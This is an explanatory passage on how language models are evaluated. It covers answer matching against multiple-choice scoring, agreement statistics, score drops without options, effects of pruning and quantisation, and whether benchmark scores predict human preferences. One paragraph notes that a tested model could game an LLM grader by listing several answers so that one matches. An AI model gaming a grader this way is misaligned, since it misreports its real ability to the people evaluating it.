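Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as a way to grade open-ended answers without people. The model being tested gets only the question and writes a reply. A second model then gets the question, the reply and a reference answer. It checks whether the reply means the same as the reference, which it can do without being able to solve the problem.

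The paper covers selecting an answer from a list that contains the right one, generating an answer without a list, and checking whether a single proposed answer is right.

A model that can check whether an answer is correct can also select the correct option, by checking each one in turn. But a model that can select the correct option may not be able to check an answer on its own. For example, it might choose iron over basalt, magma and quartz as the main material of the Earth's core, and still accept "nickel" if someone proposed it.

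Generating an answer can be harder or easier than checking one, depending on how many right answers there are. If there is only one, a model that can only check might have to try an enormous number of candidates. But "give an odd number" is easy because half of all whole numbers will do. Chandak and colleagues compare having more right answers to throwing darts at a bigger board. For the same reason, removing the options can make a question such as the one about animals and plants easier.

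### Measuring agreement with Scott's pi

A model can have similar accuracy with and without the options but get different questions right, just as its first-token and written answers can disagree despite similar accuracy. The results with and without options therefore have to be compared question by question.

Scott's pi corrects for chance agreement in the same way as Cohen's kappa, which Molfese and colleagues used for answer extraction, but it calculates that chance differently:

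π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Let p be the share of answers that are correct and q the share that the other method marks as correct. If m is the average of p and q, chance agreement is m² + (1 − m)². A pi of 1 means perfect agreement, and a pi of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| | Open-ended answer right | Open-ended answer wrong | Total |
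|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the right option | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Picks a distractor | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two results agree on 45 + 20 = 65 questions. The average share marked right is (0.50 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625, so chance agreement is 0.625² + 0.375² = 0.531. Pi is then (0.65 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531) = 0.25, well below the raw agreement of 0.65.

Cohen's kappa gives 0.30 for the same table. For a fixed amount of observed agreement, kappa rises as the two shares of right answers move apart. A test that counts too many answers as right would therefore get a higher kappa, which is why Chandak and colleagues chose pi.

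### Which method agrees with the true grades

The cleanest comparison uses MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems that also has a multiple-choice version. A program can check whether two mathematical expressions are equal, so the true grades don't depend on human judgement or a language model. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level and compared several scoring methods with the program's grades.

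| Method | Agreement with true grades (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as a judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Each option checked separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Completion scoring | 0.07 |

A very small model that was given the reference answer judged answers much better than a model with 671 billion parameters that was not, because comparing two answers is easier than solving the problem.

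When the model checked each option separately, it earned a point only if it called the right option true and every distractor false. This gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But with both accuracies near one half, a pi of 0.43 means the method disagreed with the true grade on more than a quarter of the problems, and its average was right partly because it gave points for problems the model had answered wrong.

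In 85% of the disagreements between ordinary multiple choice and the true grades, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer without the options. In the other 15%, it solved the problem without the options but got it wrong with them.

The completion-scoring figure should not be applied to tests such as ARC. The model had to rate answers to difficult mathematics without writing any working, and Chandak and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the poor result. Researchers mostly use completion scoring with base models and short factual answers. All the figures in the table also come from one fairly small model's answers.

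### Human grades on MMLU-Pro and GPQA

When a model answers in words, a person has to provide the true grade. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek v3 rate how well each of the 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions would work without its options, and they kept about 5,500. They chose 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and divided them among GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B, 200 to each. Each model also answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions.

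Two of the researchers graded every reply, using web searches and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA question. They also noted whether each question was specific enough without the options and had only one right answer. Both graders were satisfied with 493 of the MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of the GPQA questions.

On these questions, Qwen3-4B's grades agreed with the human grades almost as well as the two people's grades agreed with each other, and larger Llama and DeepSeek models were within the human range. Models that judged without a reference answer did worse, mostly by accepting wrong answers. But the human graders were usually not experts in the subject, so they too decided by comparing the reply with the reference. The result therefore shows that a model can compare the two about as well as a person can, but not that either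 would notice a faulty reference answer.

Without the options, accuracy on the 126 GPQA questions fell by more than 20 points across the models, and the best model scored 60%. The rankings of 17 models also changed, though only some of the changes were statistically significant. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while a Llama 70B model trained on output from DeepSeek R1 fell on MMLU-Pro and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune models such as the GPT series for conversation, where nobody supplies a list of answers.

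Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice in this experiment, and less with Llama 4 Scout as the grader. The cost depends mainly on how much the tested model writes, and all the models wrote more when they saw options. They typically solved the problem first. If their answer wasn't on the list, they tried again or went through the options one by one. The multiple-choice answers in this comparison were written replies, though, and first-token scoring would still be far cheaper.

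### Larger and smaller drops in 2026

Newer models also score lower without options. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 11 models averaged 66% on GPQA Diamond questions with options and 51% without. The best score fell from 91% to 77%. Five language models graded the replies by majority vote, and none graded its own.

Chen's main interest is how often every model fails on the same question, because no system that chooses among the models' answers can then get it right. All 18 models in the open-ended test failed on 10 of 79 questions. With options, there was no question that every model failed. Chen attributes the change to the format, since the scientific content is the same, and notes that guessing makes it rare for every model to fail on a multiple-choice question. Even if 18 models knew nothing and guessed independently among four options, all of them would be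 wrong only 0.6% of the time (0.75 to the power 18).

The drop is larger on doctors' exams. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested models on 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with options and 50.9% without them. MedGemma 4B and 27B, the only models in the study that specialise in medicine, had the two largest drops. Their specialist training may have also taught them the exam format, though Nananukul and Kejriwal did not test this.

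Scores drop most on calculation problems when the options are removed. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 atmospheric science problems twice, once with four options to choose from and once requiring the model to write a short program that computed the answer. The computed answer counted as right if it was within 5% of the reference value.

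| Accuracy (%) | With options | With options, corrected for guessing | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, mean of 11 models | 66 | 55 | 51 |
| GPQA Diamond, best score | 91 | 88 | 77 |
| Medical exams, mean | 82.3 | 76.4 | 50.9 |
| Atmospheric science, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5 | 92.7 | 60.0 |
| Atmospheric science, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.1 | 84.1 | 43.3 |
| Atmospheric science, GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 73.5 | 49.6 |

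Correcting for guessing reduces the average drop on GPQA from 15 points to about 4. It makes much less difference for the best score, because a model that is nearly always right guesses on few questions. On the other two sets, guessing explains only a small part of the drop.

The format also changes how the models rank. In atmospheric science, DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 8 points higher than GPT-5.5 with options and 6 points lower without them.

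Ran and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Accepting answers within 20% of the reference, to allow for rounding and near misses, raised the scores without options by only a few points. With that tolerance and the correction for guessing, the models still scored 20 to 39 points lower without the options. On another set of problems, the stronger models did about equally well with a program and with ordinary written working, which suggests that having to write a program did not put them at a disadvantage.

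Faulty answer keys mattered more. The 670 problems come from 67 templates with different numbers filled in, and 19 templates had defects. Removing the defective templates raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points without options and by 2 to 6 points with options. A model can pick a wrong official answer when it is one of the options, but will hardly ever calculate it. With the faulty problems removed, accuracy was 12 to 27 points lower without options than with them. The "12 to 39" in the paper's summary therefore combines results with and without the faulty problems, and 12 to 27 is the better estimate.

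The written replies show one way in which options help. Models often calculated the same badly wrong value with and without options, but when they had options, they chose the closest one. Chandak and colleagues give an MMLU-Pro problem where this failed, about the total change in entropy when nitrogen expands slowly at constant temperature. The answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B considered only the gas and got about 2.9 joules per kelvin in both versions. When it had options, it chose the nearest value, 3.2.

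Tests with sound and video give similar results. *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,080 questions about long recordings, both with and without answer options. Among the closed models, picking the right option only weakly predicted a good open-ended answer to the same question. On questions about when something happens, accuracy fell by about half without options, since a model can recognise a plausible time that it could not have named. Models counted poorly with or without options. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash with options (72.3% to 66.3%) but lower on open-ended answers (49.4% to 54.6%).

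*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that models score higher with answer options than without them on every video dataset it covers. The researchers matched each open-ended answer to the closest option and concluded that answer format and poor grading could not explain the whole gap.

### What else changes when the options go

A list of options shows what sort of answer is expected and how precise it should be. Without it, a question can have several good answers, only one of which matches the key. Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options from every question in their three benchmarks, without first selecting the questions that make sense without them. Some of their 31-point drop must come from this, though how much is unknown. Chen's GPQA test may have the same problem, since Chandak and colleagues' graders had set aside 72 of the 198 questions as too vague or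 as having more than one answer. A question that all 18 models fail could be hard, but it could also be one of those 72.

Removing unsuitable questions solves that problem, but the remaining questions are no longer typical of the benchmark. In the MMLU-Pro sample, the shares of law, psychology and history fell sharply, while a larger proportion of questions remained in subjects with numerical answers. The selection can also affect rankings. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropped considerably in the rankings when Chandak and colleagues used all of MMLU-Pro without options, but not when they used only the suitable questions.

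Model graders also make mistakes, and their near-human results on MMLU-Pro and GPQA don't hold everywhere. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) had medical experts grade open-ended answers from four models. On 743 valid items, the experts accepted 220 answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted 270, so the models' accuracy would be 30% by the experts' grades and 36% by DeepSeek's. Cohen's kappa between the experts and DeepSeek was 0.65. Agreement among the experts on a shared set of control questions was 0.92, measured with a version of kappa for more than two graders, after the researchers excluded one outlier.

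A senior physician looked at 74 of the disagreements. Some answers contained medical terms that don't exist, or were correct except for a false detail. Others answered a reasonable reading of the question that the exam writers had not intended. Overall, the model graded too generously, which makes the loss from removing options look smaller than it is. The experts also discarded 167 of 1,200 items as invalid, even though Lasik and colleagues had already filtered for questions that could stand alone.

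A model could also learn to exploit the grader. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, and their grading instructions may allow it. A reply can include additional correct answers as long as it covers the reference answer, but the grader is told not to assess whether the reply is correct. A model that listed three possible answers might therefore get credit if one of them matched. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that scored high only with the language-model grader would be suspect.

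Options can also lower a model's score. In 15% of the disagreements on MATH, the model solved the problem without options but chose a distractor when given them, although some of these cases may be ordinary variation between two attempts. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, includes distractors that a person had marked in advance as partially valid. When answers were ranked by probability, models ranked these distractors above the true answer about two thirds of the time. This doesn't show that the models could have written the true answer without the options.

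### Why ARC-DA gave a different result

The small gap on ARC-DA was measured under conditions that mostly favoured open-ended answers. The researchers trained UnifiedQA on 1,250 of the open-ended questions, so it had learned what kind of answer was expected, while the later studies tested models without such training. ARC-DA also lists nearly three accepted answers per question, and its human graders could accept others or give partial credit. Chandak and colleagues and the medical studies instead compared each reply with a single reference answer.

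The questions also differed. ARC-DA's questions cover school science and have answers averaging about two words, so knowing the relevant fact is nearly enough to answer them. A calculation in atmospheric science can go wrong at several steps, and a list of options gives the model a chance to recover from a mistake. ARC-DA also leaves out most of the questions that depend on their options, while the medical test kept all of its questions.

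Changes in the models probably add to the difference. UnifiedQA answered without written reasoning, so it couldn't work through the list and eliminate distractors. Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models gain more than others from seeing the options.

None of these studies changed one condition at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes. A good first step would be to run a current model, without extra training, on ARC-DA's 1,397 test questions in both formats. This would show whether the small gap found in 2021 was due to the questions or to how the researchers had prepared the model.

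## Pruned models that recognise answers they no longer produce

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, then check it with multiple-choice tests. If the scores don't drop, they assume that the model's open-ended answers haven't got worse either. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested this by asking the same questions in several formats before and after compression. The compressed model often still picked the right option for questions it could no longer answer in open-ended form. But the options were easy to tell apart, and the size of the effect depends on the model, the language and the compression method.

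### Removing half of the weights

A model's weights are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Pruning sets some of them to zero, which can save memory and computation. The simplest rule removes the smallest weights, but a small weight can matter if its input is large. Wanda, a method from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore scores each weight like this:

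importance = size of the weight × typical size of its input

Suppose an output is the sum of two weighted inputs. One has a weight of 0.1 and a typical value of 20, so it contributes 2, and the other has a weight of 0.5 and a typical value of 1, so it contributes 0.5. The simple rule removes the first weight because it is smaller, while Wanda removes the second because it contributes less, which changes the output much less. The researchers estimated typical input values from 128 samples of web text. At 50% sparsity, Wanda removes the lower-scoring half of the weights that feed each output, without retraining the model.

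Sun and colleagues measured the pruned models' average accuracy on seven standard tasks from EleutherAI's testing program, as earlier compression papers had done, so the results are easy to compare. Llama 2 70B scored 67.1% before pruning and 67.0% after. The 7B model's score fell from 59.7% to 56.2%.

### One question in three formats

Wen and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B. They tested the pruned model on TyDiQA, a set of reading questions in nine languages, with 200 questions per language. They chose several languages because the same pruning damages some far more than others. Accuracy on open-ended answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

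Each question came in three formats:

- **Open generation:** The model reads a passage and a question, then writes a short answer, always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding).
- **Candidate-shown generation:** The prompt also lists the right answer and three distractors, but the model still has to write its answer.
- **Multiple-choice scoring:** The examiner compares the log-probabilities of the four answers, much as in completion scoring.

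One question asks when the Azores were discovered. The original model wrote "Around 1427", which is the reference answer, and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". Under multiple-choice scoring, the pruned model still chose "Around 1427". Its written reply is vague rather than false, since 1427 is in the 15th century, but the scoring program accepted only replies that contained the reference answer.

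The researchers counted such cases among the questions that the original model had answered correctly in both open generation and multiple choice. After pruning, 12% of these English questions became recognition-only, meaning that the model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. The share was 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

The English figure probably reflects ordinary changes in which questions the model gets right. Because the researchers started with questions the model had got right, any change could only count as a loss. Overall English accuracy hardly fell, so the pruned model presumably gained right answers on other questions. That can't explain the Swahili result, because overall accuracy there fell sharply.

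The formats also start from different accuracies, so Wen and colleagues divided each drop by the accuracy the model could have lost in that format. In multiple choice, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, a loss of 3.2 of the 65 points above chance, or about 0.05. The average adjusted drop was 0.10 when the model was given the candidates and wrote an answer, and 0.21 when it was given no candidates, so different starting accuracies don't explain the gap.

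In a separate check, a list of candidates helped only when it contained the right answer. Accuracy was 46.9% with no candidates, 42.2% with only the three distractors and 75.8% with the right answer included. This suggests that the list doesn't help just by showing what kind of answer to give. But the 46.9% matches the original model's score, so this check seems to have been run on the model before pruning.

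### From first place to third or fourth

Greedy decoding can turn a small change in probability into a different reply. If pruning lowers the probability of "Around" from 0.40 to 0.33 and raises that of "the" from 0.35 to 0.37, the model starts with "the" instead and may write "the 15th century".

Wen and colleagues ranked all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary by their probability of coming first in the reply. The first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 after pruning for recognition-only questions, compared with 17 for questions that the original model had already got wrong. However, the first token is weak evidence about the rest of an answer. In the Azores example it ranked third, but it is probably "Around", which could begin many dates.

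Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied such changes in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. When the top two tokens were close, compression lowered the leading token about as often as it raised it. This suggests that compression doesn't specifically lower right answers, and that a right answer with a narrow lead is just easy to displace.

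If a pruned model still ranks the right answer near the top, a wider search should find it. Wen and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial replies at each step, and also drew ten random replies per question. Pruning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% with greedy decoding, but by only 2.9 points with beam search. The share of questions with a right answer among the ten replies fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

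Any model will sometimes find the right answer if given ten attempts, so the researchers also compared the two models on the questions each had missed with greedy decoding. Sampling found the right answer for 31.4% of the pruned model's misses and 19.5% of the original model's. This shows that the pruned model could still produce many of the answers it had missed, but it wouldn't help a user, who can't tell which of ten replies is right.

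A single solved example in the prompt also reduced the damage:

| Language | Became recognition-only (%) | Accuracy lost to pruning, no example (points) | Same, with one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 35 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 34 | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Swahili | 39 | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Bengali | 50 | 10.0 | 7.5 |

The example may work partly by showing how specific an answer should be. A model that has just seen an exact year as an answer is less likely to reply with a century.

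Bengali had the largest share of recognition-only questions, but one example recovered only a quarter of the loss. Sampling found the right answer for 12% of the pruned model's misses in Bengali and Telugu, compared with 59% in Swahili. Choosing the right option is therefore poor evidence that a model was close to writing it.

### What the options and the passage leave untested

The distractors were right answers to other questions in the same language, so many may have been easy to reject. As a check, Wen and colleagues replaced them with the three answers spelled most like the right one. Pruning then lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 85.0% to 82.1%, and the average share of recognition-only questions hardly changed (26.5%, compared with 27.2%).

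This rules out differences in spelling, but the new distractors still belonged to other questions. A harder test would include the pruned model's own wrong reply. If "the 15th century" had been an option, the model might well have ranked it above "Around 1427", having just generated it. The paper's "recognition" can mean only that the model ranks the right answer above three unrelated ones.

Wen and colleagues ask whether pruning erases knowledge or makes it harder to produce, but the model could find the answers in the passage it was given. The experiment therefore tests the ability to extract an answer from a passage more than the ability to recall a stored fact.

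The pattern also appeared in other models and on another test. On TyDiQA, 38.7% of the questions became recognition-only for Mistral 7B and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini, compared with 28.1% for Qwen3-8B. On XQuAD, another multilingual reading test, 31.9% did for Qwen3-8B. Pruning with text from all nine languages instead of only English raised both open-ended and multiple-choice scores but left the gap between them almost unchanged.

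Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the 8B and 14B versions clearly kept their multiple-choice scores while their open-ended answers got worse. The smaller ones lost at least as much in multiple choice as in open-ended answers, so their benchmark scores did reflect the damage. Phi-3-mini is also small but shows a large gap between the two, so size can't be the only cause. The study didn't test models above 14B, long answers or lighter pruning.

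### The same accuracy with different answers

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, had already found that pruning hurt a model's ability to recall answers more than its ability to select them. On trivia questions without options, pruned Vicuna chat models fell below 95% of their original performance, the study's threshold for counting a model as intact, once 30% to 35% of their weights were gone. MMLU scores fell more gradually, and the researchers think this is because the model only has to select an answer, not generate one.

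When the prompt included documents containing the answer, Vicuna 7B met the standard up to about 40% sparsity and Vicuna 13B up to about 50%. Qwen3-8B's small loss in English fits this result, but its loss in Swahili was large, so supplying a text doesn't always prevent large losses from pruning.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) looked mainly at quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Across six quantisation schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within about two points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. The researchers call these changes flips.

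A small disturbance to a model changes its wrong answers more often than its right ones, because models are less confident in their wrong answers. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B's top option led the second by an average of 0.76 in probability when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Some of the changed wrong answers become right, which helps offset the right answers lost, even though three of the four options are wrong.

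*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) found the same thing in published results. Of 1,707 evaluations of compressed models, 145 had exactly the same accuracy as the original model, yet in half of these, more than 7% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 MMLU answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

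Flips show that a model has changed, but not that its writing is worse, so Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade conversations on a ten-point scale. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 originally and between 6.80 and 7.23 when quantised. Only the original gave the answer the researchers accepted to a question about what happens to a satellite's orbit when the satellite slows down. Some quantised versions of the smaller models scored higher than the originals, which the researchers attributed to noise in the grading. On TriviaQA, an open-ended trivia test, only 2% to 4% of answers flipped, so quantisation did little harm to short factual answers in the large models they tested.

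### Separating the format from the task

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, report a much larger contrast. After Wanda removed half of its weights, Llama 3.1 8B kept 84% of its score on multiple-choice knowledge tests and 40% on reasoning tests. But these percentages aren't corrected for guessing. On MMLU the model fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, so it kept 66% of its raw score but only 43% of its score above chance. GPQA Diamond counts as 70% retained, although the pruned model's 23.3% is below chance.

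When they quantised Llama to 4 bits with a method called GPTQ, its MMLU score stayed at 61.4%, while its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with written solutions, fell from 30.2% to 19.8%. Guessing can't explain this difference, but the format may not be the cause either, because the tests also differ in subject and number of steps.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, avoided both problems by asking the same questions in different formats and correcting for chance. They pruned, quantised or otherwise damaged eight models and fitted this formula to the results:

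share of ability kept = exp(−n × h)

Here h is the strength of the damage and n is how fragile a task is in a given format. Under compression, n was typically 1.4 times as large for writing a bare answer as for choosing one. If a model keeps 80% of its ability to choose, it should keep about 73% of its ability to write the answer (0.8 to the power 1.4). For an answer in JSON the factor was 2.1, so the model should keep about 63%.

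Producing an answer is thus more fragile than choosing one, but the difference is usually modest, and requiring a specific layout increases it. In the most fragile format, which required models to give the answer twice, most errors by moderately damaged models were replies that broke the layout, and 79% of those replies still contained the right answer. The order in which short tasks failed did not reliably predict the order for long tasks such as coding and multi-step reasoning.

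Compression does sometimes seem to destroy an ability. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and retrained it on the original model's answers. The pruned model regained about 90% of its score on tests such as PIQA and ARC, but only 63% on tasks that required writing. Even after full retraining on thousands of solved school mathematics problems, it solved at most 51.5% of such problems, compared with 79.3% before pruning. By contrast, one solved example had recovered most of the loss in Arabic.

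Multiple-choice tests can also favour the wrong compression method. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, compressed models made up of many small networks, called experts, of which only a few process each token. They either removed half of the experts or merged similar ones:

| Qwen3-30B, accuracy (%) | Multiple choice | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.1 | 55.8 |
| Half the experts removed | 50.3 | 54.1 |
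| Experts merged to half the number | 54.2 | 36.4 |

Someone who looked only at multiple-choice scores would choose merging, which is much worse for coding. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) found a similar weakness on multilingual business tasks. Merging experts to reduce their number by a quarter kept 97.7% of Qwen3-30B's score on tasks such as classification, but only 62.5% on tasks that required writing.

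The model with half its experts removed lost 22 points in multiple choice and less than two in coding, the reverse of the pattern in Qwen3-8B. Lasby and colleagues had used examples of code to decide which experts to remove. When they used general web text instead, coding accuracy collapsed, in several cases to zero, while multiple-choice scores rose slightly.

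## Predicting other tasks from multiple-choice scores across models

A model can keep its multiple-choice score after pruning while its written answers get worse. But people usually read benchmark tables to choose between different models, and for that the scores only need to rank the models correctly.

A claim that multiple-choice results carry over to other tasks can mean three things: a model gets the same questions right with and without options, its accuracy is similar in both formats, or the models that score higher in multiple choice also do better on other tasks. Earlier experiments gave plenty of evidence against the first two. The third could still hold, because the ranking wouldn't change if every model lost the same number of points without the options. In practice, some models do change places.

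Strong models score much higher on MMLU by letter than by completion, but the two scoring methods rank models similarly. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.92 between the two scores across 70 models.

### A ranking of five models

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orders. It is 1 if they are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

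ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The scores in this example are invented.

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Rank | Satisfied users (%) | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Medium | 55 | 4 | 45 | 4 | 0 |
| Large A | 84 | 3 | 75 | 1 | 4 |
| Large B | 86 | 2 | 72 | 2 | 0 |
| Large C | 88 | 1 | 70 | 3 | 4 |

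The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the scores instead of the ranks, is 0.99. But for the three large models alone, ρ is −1, so the one with the highest multiple-choice score is the one that users like least.

Adding weak models hides this problem. If five more models rank below the small one, in the same order on both measures, ρ rises to 0.95, but the two measures still rank the three large models in opposite orders.

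Large models trained with a lot of computation are better than small ones at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will correlate if the models differ enough in size. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. A high correlation across a wide range of models is therefore weak evidence that two tests measure the same ability, and it doesn't show that either test can distinguish models of similar strength.

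### Predicting which models people prefer

On the website Arena, people write a prompt and vote for the better of two models' replies. The votes give each model a rating. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these ratings with ability estimates from multiple-choice tests. It used first-token probabilities from 189 models on 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, MMLU and GPQA Diamond. The prompts had no solved examples, and the models could not reason in writing before answering.

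Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike, but some are worse than others. In one ARC item, the right answer is the Sun, and Saturn is a distractor that attracts models with partial knowledge. The researchers therefore started from a formula that psychologists use for human tests:

P(option) ∝ exp(a × ability + c)

The number c measures how attractive an option is in general, and a measures how that attractiveness changes with ability. In an invented question with three options, the right one has a = 1 and c = 0, a plausible distractor has a = 0 and c = 0.5, and a silly one has a = −1 and c = −0.5. As ability rises from −1 to 1, the probability of choosing the right option rises from 10% to 59%. The probability of choosing the silly distractor falls from 45% to 5%, while that of the plausible one falls only from 45% to 36%. A model that picks the silly distractor is probably weaker than one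 that picks the plausible distractor, although both are wrong.

Fei and colleagues added terms to the formula for estimating ability to account for how confident a model's probabilities are, which answer positions it favours and how it guesses on hard questions. For the 48 models that also had Arena ratings in July 2026, the resulting estimates had a rank correlation of 0.920 with the ratings. Plain accuracy had a correlation of 0.866, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on the new method. Without the added terms, the formula did worse than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.766 when it used the full probabilities and 0.831 when it used only the chosen options. Information about wrong answers seems to help only after correcting for habits unrelated to knowledge.

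This is good evidence that a quick letter-based test can roughly predict which models people like. But the 189 models ranged from 70 million to 235 billion parameters and came out between 2019 and 2026. The 48 with ratings are probably a stronger and more similar group, but a single correlation across all 48 doesn't measure how well the method ranks the top ten.

The method also allows a shorter test. Fei and colleagues ranked the models using only the 41 most informative questions. Kendall's tau between this ranking and the one from all the questions was 0.85, which means that about 7.5% of the pairs of models were in a different order. This figure measures agreement with the longer multiple-choice test, not with Arena.

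*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) found similar results with much earlier models and more detailed human judgements. The study compared four Llama 2 chat models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with GPT-3.5. More than 2,000 paid annotators judged 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, on topics from recipes to computer code. At least three people rated each pair of replies on a seven-point scale. The researchers compared the ratings in 55 categories with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks.

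Most of the benchmarks correlated well with the human ratings. The correlations were among the strongest for ARC, PIQA and HellaSwag, and among the weakest for OpenBookQA. But ratings for help with language and for open question answering correlated little with most benchmarks, and ratings for safety tended to fall as benchmark scores rose.

Four models are too few to support such detailed conclusions. Two unrelated rankings of four models have a 1 in 24 chance of agreeing perfectly. Comparing 160 benchmarks with 55 categories gives 8,800 pairs, so about 370 perfect matches would be expected by chance. The models also belong to one family and differ mainly in size, and almost any two tests correlate across such models.

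The paper reports that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations and presents them as a sign of several distinct abilities. But data from four models can't give more than three dimensions, because a correlation uses only each model's distance from the average, and the distances for three models determine the fourth.

Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's human ratings from a formula fitted to the other three. Most predictions came close to the real ratings. But each formula used about 150 benchmark scores and was fitted to only three models, so many different formulas would have fitted perfectly. The researchers warn against applying the results to other models.

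When Hugging Face chose tests for the second version of its leaderboard in 2024, it wanted harder questions on knowledge and mathematics, as well as tests that tracked human preference. It chose MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning and language tasks, partly because other teams had found that both agreed fairly well with Arena. Scores on the two tests also correlated with each other. Hugging Face added IFEval because people value a model that follows instructions.

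The leaderboard's average changed too, because averaging raw scores can rank models incorrectly. Hugging Face gives an example with two tests, one with two options per question and one with written answers. Model A scores 52% and 0%, and model B scores 40% and 10%. A has the higher raw average, 26% against 25%, although its 52% is barely above chance. After correction for guessing, with scores below chance counted as zero, A averages 2% and B averages 5%.

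### Predicting practical work

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that popular benchmarks predict practical usefulness poorly. As part of their evidence, they compare models on OpenBookQA, on extracting names and other items from text, and on StackUnseen, a set of coding questions. A model that does well on one of these doesn't always do well on the others.

This comparison is weak evidence that multiple-choice scores don't predict performance on other tasks. The chart has no correlation coefficient, so a reader can't tell whether the rankings disagree broadly or only a few models of similar strength swap places. The paper's main example compares Arena ratings with "ARC", but this is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles and not a multiple-choice benchmark. The researchers recommend judging models by their average performance over a wide range of tasks, which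 is sensible whether or not the chart is convincing.

### Choosing training data with small models

Developers also use benchmark scores to predict how models will compare before training them. To choose between two collections of training text, they commonly train a small model on each, then train the large model on the collection that produced the higher score. This works only if small models' scores put the collections in the same order as large models' scores would.

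In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 collections. They trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, using three random seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. They measured success by decision accuracy, the share of the 300 possible pairs of collections in which the better collection for the small models is also the better one for the billion-parameter models.

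Decision accuracy was about 80% with models of 150 million parameters, compared with 50% by chance. The score used was the average on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, all with completion scoring. Because the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, training a model of 150 million parameters took only about 2% of the computation needed for one of the largest models.

ARC's easier set gave good predictions even from tiny models, but HellaSwag needed much larger ones. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was of little use until the models being compared were almost as large as the target model.

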